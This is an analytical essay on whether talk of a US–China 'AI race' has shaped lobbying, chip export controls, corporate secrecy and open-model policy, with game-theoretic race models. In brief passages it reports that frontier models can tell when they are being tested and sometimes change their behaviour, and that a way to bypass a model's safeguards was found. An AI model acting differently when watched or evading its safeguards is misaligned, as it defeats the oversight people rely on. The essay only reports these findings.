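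But the competition frame appeared in only 1.3 per cent of that year's AI articles. More than 95 per cent of the AI articles used none of the four frames, and many were plain financial reporting. The competition frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, two years before China published its plan, then fell and levelled off. So much of the later increase in stories about an AI race came from the growth in AI coverage overall.

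The count also includes plenty of material that has nothing to do with China. The researchers searched for mentions of AI within 20 characters of words such as "battle", "rivalry" or "arms race", which also picks up companies competing for customers and staff. A good deal of the race language in these years was corporate publicity: three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, accounted for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or about 30 per cent, with 380 from PR Newswire alone.

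Imbrie and colleagues worry that a competitive narrative could undermine international work on AI standards and safety. They didn't measure whether it does, and their data end before the 2021 commission report, the chip controls and ChatGPT. In an earlier study, CSET's *Mainframes*, the researchers found that writers and speakers mostly used the competitive frame to explain the state of the world. In the United States, the people who used it to urge a change of course came mainly from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

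### Who promoted the race, and for what

"When the Chips Are Down" (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, tracks these advocates. Liu based her history of the race narrative for Transformer on this research, and her article gives many cases in which a company or investor invoked China to support a specific request.

| Who | What they wanted | How China came into it |
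|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook, 2018 | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition | Americans would "fall behind Chinese competitors" |
| Palantir and Scale AI | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI | China would own or integrate the technology first |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | China could overtake the United States economically and militarily |
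| A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data-centre building and looser copyright rules | Its submission to the White House named China more than 30 times |
| Nvidia | Freer chip exports | America wins by sharing its technology with the world |

Each of these requests would have helped the business that made it, or at least not hurt it. Companies that sell AI to the military wanted military budgets, a chipmaker wanted exports, and a developer that competes with Chinese labs wanted those labs to have fewer chips. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race label a "critical asset" for American AI firms. Rendall and colleagues compare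 the lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

People can have an interest in a claim and still believe it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, then launched a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He might have written the essay to promote the fund, or he might have invested according to what he believed. Liu herself accepts that some advocates are true believers.

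Industry may have gained influence partly by sticking to its message. *International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024) examined a 300,000-word sample from Britain, the European Union and the United States. Industry speakers used a race metaphor very consistently, while campaigners and academics switched between many metaphors. A politician looking for a simple way to talk about AI would have found it in the race metaphor.

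### Did the argument change any decisions?

Race language is easiest to document in arguments against regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win at AI. He argues that this trade makes sense only if the lead gained lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away. Abiri disputes all three conditions. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

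Abiri's examples of the race argument against regulation include Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI, which wrote of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri shows that the argument is widespread and probably bad, but not that regulation would have been stricter without it. He also acknowledges that technology companies made similar arguments about competition before AI became the subject.

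*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. It reports that industry witnesses tied light regulation to American values and to hostile competition between countries, and that several senators then made the same connection. The witnesses may have persuaded them. But witnesses normally speak before the questioning starts, so senators who already agreed with them would also have seemed to follow their lead.

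Warnings about losing to China were prominent in two legislative fights, which had different outcomes. In Congress in 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned that the country would lose the arms race to China without it. The House passed the moratorium, but it did not become law. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2024 safety bill that Andreessen Horowitz had opposed. Such warnings therefore cannot be enough on their own to win, and they were one of many arguments against the California bill.

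Officials have also cited the race to justify decisions they had already made. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 showed the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind the order. R1 can hardly have prompted a decision made the day it was released, though Trump may have acted on a more general fear of China.

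In May 2026 the Trump administration postponed an executive order on AI safety. Critics would expect race thinking to cause such a delay, but ordinary lobbying by companies that dislike safety rules could also cause it, so the postponement by itself is weak evidence for either explanation. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes a "remarkable collision" in American policy over the following two months between the view of AI as a shared danger and the view of it as a race against an adversary. It observes that many of the big players want to believe both. If so, an official who talks about the race may still support safeguards.

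These episodes are good evidence that people cite the race to argue for what they want. They don't establish that the argument caused any of the decisions, because no one has shown that a decision would have gone differently without it.

### Chip exports

American policy on selling AI chips to China comes closer to a test of whether race language changes policy, because the policy reversed while the language stayed the same. Biden's controls, which the Commerce Department tightened in 2023 and 2024, made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Under Trump, Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He argued it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

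People outside government also use the race to argue for both policies. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund and former congressman Will Hurd argued in a Johns Hopkins University debate, reported by IT Brief New Zealand, that chip controls give the United States a real advantage in the AI race. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* cites poorly communicated controls as one reason other countries are turning away from American technology, to China's benefit.

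Wanting to beat China may explain why chip sales to it became a question of national strategy, even though it doesn't determine whether officials allow them. So the reversal doesn't quite show that race talk is only a justification for choices officials make for other reasons.

The Biden and Trump administrations differed partly in what they thought winning the race meant. Biden's advisers worried that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, and on that view it makes sense to withhold chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near, including Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If the goal is market share, selling chips looks like winning. The word "race" was used for both views, so the views explain the policies better than the word does.

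The companies with access to the White House had also changed, and the new policy suited Nvidia's interests much better than the old one. This is some evidence that race language dresses up commercial interests. The original controls are evidence against that view, because commercial lobbying cannot easily explain a policy that the largest chipmaker opposed and that cost powerful American companies sales in a huge market. Phenomenal World wrote that national security took "unimpeachable priority" over selling key technology to rivals.

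Drawing on reporting by WIRED, Liu also traces how the idea reached the officials who acted on it. Jason Matheny worked at the 2021 national commission on AI, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan both later advised the White House on technology. WIRED linked the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. This is the best evidence that beliefs about a race changed what a government did. But it concerns the worked-out views of a few specialists, who might have reached them without the slogan. It also doesn't show whether race talk keeps mutual limits off the agenda, since both administrations were choosing between ways to win.

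### How rivals read the talk

The clearest case of one side reading the other's words as intent is the American response to China's 2017 AI plan. After the plan was published, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* describing a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Four years later the American commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." But the plan was a government programme, so the Americans were reacting to a commitment as well as to its wording.

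Evidence for the reverse direction is very thin. It rests mainly on the remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai, that the first line of the 2025 AI Action Plan had made things hard for Chinese advocates of guardrails. The speaker is unnamed, and the remark reached print second-hand. Sacks is also a critic of the framing. On a 2026 panel broadcast as Sinica Podcast's *Tech, Rivalry, and Competing Visions of the Future*, she said that "rivalry serves specific actors and specific interests", after another panellist defended the word because both sides believe in the rivalry. The Shanghai remark may still be true, but it describes how one person saw the debate in China and doesn't identify any safeguard that China dropped or weakened as a result.

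China's Five-Year Plan, released eight months after the American Action Plan, would have been an obvious place to say that China was in a race to AGI, but its wording on AGI was cautious. This suggests that the Action Plan had not convinced Beijing that it was in such a race. Chinese officials may also have noticed that the Action Plan included measures that don't fit a race in which each country keeps its technology to itself, such as support for openly released models.

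There is a general reason to expect deeds to alarm a rival more than speeches. Politicians who intend to race will promise to win, but so will many who only want votes, so the promise reveals little about which kind they are. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States will hold back. He expects to hear victory speeches 90 per cent of the time from a country that means to race and 70 per cent of the time from one that doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a speech lowers his estimate to

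(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.54.

Now suppose he sees chip controls instead, and thinks a racing country would impose them 80 per cent of the time and a restrained one 30 per cent of the time. His estimate that the other country is restrained falls to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.32) = 0.36. In the trust dilemma described earlier, holding back is worthwhile only if that estimate is above one half, so he would race after seeing the controls but not after hearing the speech. The numbers are invented. Words matter most when the listener is already close to undecided, and an official who started at 52 per cent would race after the speech alone.

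Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* finds that a spiral of this kind is already under way and attributes it to actions, namely American technology controls and China's response. It describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Chinese officials had faced chip controls for almost three years when the Action Plan appeared, so they would have learned little about American intentions from its line about global dominance. Opponents of guardrails in Beijing could still have quoted the line to support their case, and the participant in Shanghai may have meant only that.

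## Has AI development become more secretive, and is race thinking the reason?

AI developers publish less about how they build their best models than they did before talk of an arms race spread in 2017, which is what we would expect if that talk had made them more secretive. But at least one developer planned to become less open before many people were talking about an arms race, and developers now publish more about how their models behave. Governments began restricting the models themselves in 2025, and the rivalry between the United States and China is much easier to see in those decisions than in the developers'.

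### From open papers to system cards

In the 2010s, companies published much of their best AI research. OpenAI's founders promised in December 2015 to encourage their staff to publish and to share any patents with the world. In June 2017, Google researchers posted a paper describing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and competitors copied it.

Privately, not all of OpenAI's founders expected it to stay open. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his co-founder Elon Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought openness helped with recruitment for the time being. (OpenAI published the email in 2024, after Musk sued.) OpenAI said publicly in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Sutskever wrote his email before "AI arms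 race" became a common phrase, so the phrase is unlikely to have given him the idea of sharing less.

OpenAI first held back a well-known model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which could write passable news stories. It withheld the full version because people might use it for spam and disinformation. It then released larger and larger versions, and published the full model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could read how the model worked throughout those nine months.

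OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-4 in March 2023. It sold access to the model but left its size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Withholding these details does little to stop customers from misusing a model they can already use, but it does more to stop other developers from building one. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that GPT-4 had been hard to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same thing, but he didn't mention China.

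Other developers became more guarded too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months to avoid helping competitors. In 2024, OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

Yet companies also began to publish *system cards*, which describe a model's abilities and risks and the tests used to assess them. These can be long and unflattering. Rendall and colleagues cite page 46 of the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, among other sources, for the finding that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Readers learn a lot about what can go wrong with a model but usually very little about how to build one. OpenAI had more or less predicted this in its charter, where it said that sharing safety and policy research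 would matter more as other publishing declined.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The best attempt to measure how much AI developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in 2023. They listed 100 things a developer could disclose about how it builds a model, how the model works and how people use it, and gave a point for each one disclosed. The highest scores among the ten companies in the first edition ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

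Since then, the average score has risen and then fallen. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) reported in the 2024 edition that the average had risen by 21 points, to 58 out of 100. All eight developers scored in both editions improved. AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reported that the average then dropped to 40 in December 2025.

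Part of that drop comes from the researchers adding some new indicators and including companies with very low scores. Stanford HAI reports that xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, among the lowest scores in the index's history. But those two companies cannot account for most of the fall. The thirteen companies averaged 40 points, and without xAI and Midjourney the average is about 45 ((13 × 40 − 28) / 11), still 13 points below the 2024 average.

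A national race explains these scores poorly. It should push all American developers toward secrecy, especially those building the strongest models. But IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14, and Midjourney, whose image generator has little military use, was as closed as any company on the list. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) places the five companies it scored from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading developers, in the middle. It attributes this to big companies wanting to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but having no incentive to be highly transparent.

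Who a company sells to seems to matter more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* compares four companies that sell to other businesses with nine that sell partly or wholly to consumers. The first group earned about five times as many points on average on questions about how they built their models. Business customers may ask harder questions before they buy, or the companies that sell to them may have less to hide. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives.

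The index has a serious weakness as a test of the race argument. Companies earn points for answering many kinds of questions, including ones about labour and environmental impact, and the score cannot reflect how much a single secret matters. A company could score 95 while hiding the training method that a foreign rival most wanted. The index is therefore good evidence of what companies tell the public, but weaker evidence of what they hide from each other or from China.

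### When governments restrict models

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies and for models whose weights were already public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation.

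The administration that talked more about winning the race lifted the control, and two months later it published an action plan with "race" in its title. Officials can evidently believe in the race and still decide to sell more freely, as they did with chips.

A year later the same administration went much further than the rule it had dropped. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

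Officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of why the models were restricted. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He demanded that Anthropic apply for licences case by case. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), a Chinese report on a copy of his letter obtained by Bloomberg. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration, which it said turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

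*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who gave another reason for the order, saying that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. If that loss of trust prompted the order, foreign spying may have been more its legal grounds than its motive. Lutnick had relied on a law that permits export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence might use, so he had to cite a foreign threat whatever his other concerns.

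The Commerce Department lifted the export controls, and access began returning on July 1, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Only some trusted American organisations regained access to Mythos, which Anthropic designed for cybersecurity professionals.

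China has been restricting people as well as technology. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. They feared that travellers might reveal China's progress in AI, or that the Americans might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. China has since expanded its travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms, according to a headline accompanying The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).

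That article, a Reuters report from July 2026, describes a possible larger change. Over the previous month, China's commerce ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones. Two of the three anonymous sources said the talks covered both open and closed models. One said officials also discussed treating any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as an offence under the national security law. The officials had not made any decisions, and the limits might apply only to future models.

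Two of the sources said that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might deploy it against China. This is a security dilemma. American officials restricted Mythos partly because it was dangerous, and Chinese officials took the same danger as a reason to guard their own models. The founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360 went further and said China needed a Mythos of its own. Knowing what Mythos could do was enough to prompt these reactions, without any American politician's promise to win a race.

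Secrecy is hardest to measure in classified work. In June 2025, Anthropic announced models for US national security agencies and said that only people in classified settings could use them. By July, the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts are public, but much of the work done under them is not. Armed forces also classify their work in peacetime and in fields where nobody speaks of a race, so the existence of secret AI projects is weak evidence that talk of an arms race increases secrecy.

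### The evidence Anthropic redacted

Companies increasingly show sensitive evidence to selected outsiders and keep it from everyone else. In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually wide access to Anthropic's internal data so that it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its findings that November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

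Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have read it differently if they had seen it.

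The same arrangement applied to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which the evaluators read a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. They agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This secrecy concerns whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, which the public has a strong interest in knowing.

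Anthropic's explanation does not make clear which developers it was hiding the evidence from. "Other AI developers" includes OpenAI and Google as well as DeepSeek. Anthropic might have wanted to protect its commercial lead, to avoid speeding up AI development everywhere, which would be a safety reason, or to avoid speeding it up in China. Any or all of these motives could have led to the same redactions. Still, its wording refers to developers in general and does not mention a country.

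### What reasons did they give?

The table sorts the main cases by the reason the people responsible gave, or the reason reporters learned from their sources.

| Who and when | What they held back or restricted | Reason given | Tied to another country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | The full GPT-2 model, for nine months | Misuse | No |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-4's size, data and training method | Competition and safety | No |
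| OpenAI, 2024 | o1's raw reasoning | Competitive advantage, user experience, monitoring | No |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Some research papers, for six months | Competition between companies | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Staff access to work on new models | Copying and spying, after DeepSeek's R1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Evidence in METR's assessment | Could accelerate other developers | Not stated |
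| US government, January 2025 | Exports of closed model weights | National security | Yes |
| Chinese authorities, 2025 | Researchers' travel to the United States | Leaks and detention | Yes |
| US government, June 2026 | Foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign military intelligence; the company's "recklessness" | Partly |
| Chinese ministries, 2026 | Foreign access to top models (under discussion) | National security | Yes |

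Of the ten cases, all four government decisions are tied at least partly to another country, but only one of the six company decisions is. In that case, the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal security and had sped up the effort after the release of DeepSeek's R1, which OpenAI suspected of copying its models. These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so the proportions matter less than the difference between companies and governments.

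Stated reasons can be misleading, since a company that wants to protect its profits will prefer to talk about safety. But American developers, including OpenAI, have often found it useful to talk about China. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4's methods secret mainly because of China, it would have had good reason to say so, because the explanation would have sounded patriotic. It cited competition and safety instead, which makes a commercial motive more likely.

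Legal exposure probably matters for training data, although none of the ten gave it as a reason. A company that hides its data to avoid being sued is unlikely to say so. Meta's researchers named their data sources, including a collection of books called Books3, in their February 2023 paper on the first Llama model. Authors who sued Meta that July cited the paper in their complaint. When Meta released Llama 2 later that month, its researchers described the data only in general terms. The lawsuit came too late to explain the change by itself, but Meta's lawyers could have anticipated the suit.

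The government cases show that rivalry between states leads to restrictions, but they are much weaker evidence that *calling* AI development a race does. Export controls on sensitive technology are far older than the phrase "AI arms race", and American talk of a race was at least as prominent when the government withdrew the weights rule as when it restricted Fable and Mythos. The difference by June 2026 was that models could find and exploit security flaws. Officials in both countries were reacting to that ability, which would have worried them even if nobody had called AI development a race.

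Even with these restrictions, AI development is far less closed than nuclear weapons research was. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that secrecy and technology controls had not yet reached the level of the nuclear arms race. They cited a 2025 paper that predates the order against Anthropic and the talks in Beijing, but their judgement still seems right, because people can buy monthly access to AI models and nobody could buy access to a bomb design. They also predict that racing will promote secrecy and make public debate about superintelligence harder. This prediction is about the effects of racing itself, so it could come true even if nobody called AI development a race.

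### Openness as a way to win

Race thinking can also lead governments to promote open models and companies to release them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommends that the federal government encourage open-source and open-weight AI, because American open models could become global standards in business and research. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and Sam Altman said he wanted the world to build on an open system created in the United States. But the plan also calls for some secrecy, recommending that American AI companies be protected from spies and insider threats.

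The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have gone further and continue to release strong models that anyone can download. This contradicts the idea that rivalry leads every developer to keep its models closed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the Chinese government could stop these releases. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

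Webster gives several reasons why openness suits China for now. Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, improve the country's image and may send customers to its cloud companies. They help start-ups attract investors and talented staff. Chinese laboratories also have too few chips to serve large numbers of users while training their next models, so it makes sense to let people run the models on their own machines. Cheap open models also threaten the high prices that American companies charge, which may please leaders in Beijing who resent American chip controls. Only this last reason is plainly about beating the United States, though the others also help China compete.

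Most of these reasons are stronger for a developer that is behind. A company with the best model loses a valuable lead by publishing it, whereas a follower loses little and gains attention. Chinese laboratories may therefore be open partly because they are behind, and could become less open if they caught up. Open weights are also a limited kind of openness. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' parameters and detailed technical papers, but not its training data.

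Neither country had clearly tightened its policy on open models by mid-August 2026. The American order in June covered only two closed models, although some American experts wanted to regulate the use of Chinese models. Chinese officials were still undecided. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17 that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster disagrees, noting that the wording goes back to China's 2017 AI plan and that Xi also called for security, controllability and better safeguards against loss of control.

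Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will make Beijing change course. The government already watches the Chinese internet closely, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could make Beijing change course, though they evidently had not done so yet.

Chinese legal experts discussed tighter rules at a roundtable in May 2026, which was summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court and reported by The Straits Times. They proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file paperwork, while more advanced technology should go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would either not be released publicly or be kept inside China. Under such a system, a Chinese laboratory that caught up with the Americans might no longer be allowed to release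 its best model openly.

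## Does secrecy make a race safer or more dangerous?

Secrecy can make an AI race safer by stopping a rival from catching up, or more dangerous by leaving the rival to guess how far behind it is. Whether the secrecy that critics call unnecessary is justified may depend on the kind of information. Keeping a model's weights secret prevents rivals from misusing them, but rivals who never learn of an accident could repeat it.

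### A model of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

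A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards that rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing. If it chooses safety level *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, and winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the laggard values that success at 1 − *e*. So the laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

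(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's best safety level is therefore the gap divided by enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues get the same answer. They explain that at that level, the laggard's gain from winning would not make up for the extra risk.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster drops to 60 per cent. The laggard could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain no more than by letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

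Armstrong and colleagues compared this *public information* setting with two others. In the *private information* setting, each team knows only its own capability, and in the *no information* setting, it doesn't know even that. The researchers thought the *no information* setting was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

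The table uses their formulas to give the chance of disaster in a race between two teams, before anyone knows how big the gap in capability will be. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap when µ is 1, but only half of that gap when µ is 2.

| µ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
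| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which they call an information hazard. But frontier developers in 2026 test their own models extensively, so the realistic choice is between private and public information, and neither is always safer. With private information, a team of capability *x* facing enmity *e* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the big risks, and a weak team can win only if its rival is weak too. With public information, two strong teams will also take big risks if they learn that they are close in capability. That makes private information safer when µ is 2. When µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, public information is safer, and by the same formulas it stays safer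 until µ reaches about 1.67.

Lower enmity reduces the danger in both settings. If race framing convinces each side that the other's success would be a catastrophe, it raises enmity and makes disaster more likely. The model therefore supports the critics on hostility but often not on secrecy, since hiding capabilities from a rival can make disaster less likely. Enmity also matters more than secrecy in these examples. With µ at 2, enmity at 1 and capabilities public, the risk is 42 per cent. Hiding capabilities would cut it to 33 per cent, and halving enmity would cut it to 23 per cent.

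The two effects may be hard to separate. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust, and they list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. When µ is 2 and enmity is 0.5, moving from public to secret capabilities lowers the risk from 23 to 19 per cent if enmity stays the same, but the whole benefit disappears if secrecy raises enmity to about 0.66.

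It isn't clear that race framing raises enmity, which here means how much a team would lose if its rival succeeded. The framing changes that only if it changes what people expect the rival to do with its success. Some enmity may also be justified. A government with good reason to think its rival would use powerful AI to coerce it will have a high *e* whatever anyone calls the competition.

### When a rival has to guess

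In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is enough. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the earlier one.

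Whether secrecy makes a race safer depends partly on how much luck decides the winner. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. States that learn they are close have a reason to cut corners only if doing so makes them much more likely to win, which it doesn't when the race depends mostly on luck. In the paper's main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m*, which rises as luck matters less, is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is above.

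Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high once developers are improving a known design. By that standard, AI development has probably become more decisive since they wrote, because developers now know much more about how to build capable models. That strengthens the case for hiding capabilities. But whether hiding them makes the race safer depends on decisiveness (*m*), which nobody has measured for AI.

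Race talk may also do harm by making a small lead seem decisive. In the model, states that believe this cut more corners, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress may add needless risk if it is unfounded. A politician who insists that every month counts is implying that a small lead will settle the race. If officials believe that and it is false, they will accept dangers that gain them very little.

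The paper illustrates its model with four historical races, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals, who didn't know how far it had got, did not race to match it. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which had underestimated Soviet progress, revived a delayed project and launched its own satellite four months later. In the paper's example of secrecy backfiring, the United States built up its missiles after greatly overestimating Soviet forces. These cases fit the model, but they can't test it because there is only one of each kind and they were chosen to illustrate it.

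The missile case also reveals a weakness in both models. In them, teams that cannot see each other still know the true range of possible capabilities and guess sensibly within it. But defence planners have reasons to guess high, since they will get more blame for underestimating an enemy than for overestimating one. If enmity is 1 and the true gap is 0.6, a leader that knows the gap chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If the leader fears the gap is only 0.1, it chooses 0.1, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which overestimating a rival similarly adds to the risk.

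The critics are right that secrecy can intensify a race, but only if it makes rivals overestimate each other and the leader responds by cutting corners. A laggard that overestimates the leader might give up instead, which would make the race safer.

The effect of secrecy also depends on who lacks the information. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that effective spying amounts to public information, because each government knows what the other can do whether or not anyone publishes it. If American and Chinese intelligence agencies spy effectively, official secrecy about AI capabilities mainly keeps the facts from citizens and outside scientists. Secrecy then has its usual drawbacks without the safety benefit that private information has in the models.

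### Publishing the recipe

When a company publishes an AI system's test scores, rivals learn how far behind they are, whereas publishing its training method helps them catch up. The models above cover only the first kind of openness, because capability is fixed in them.

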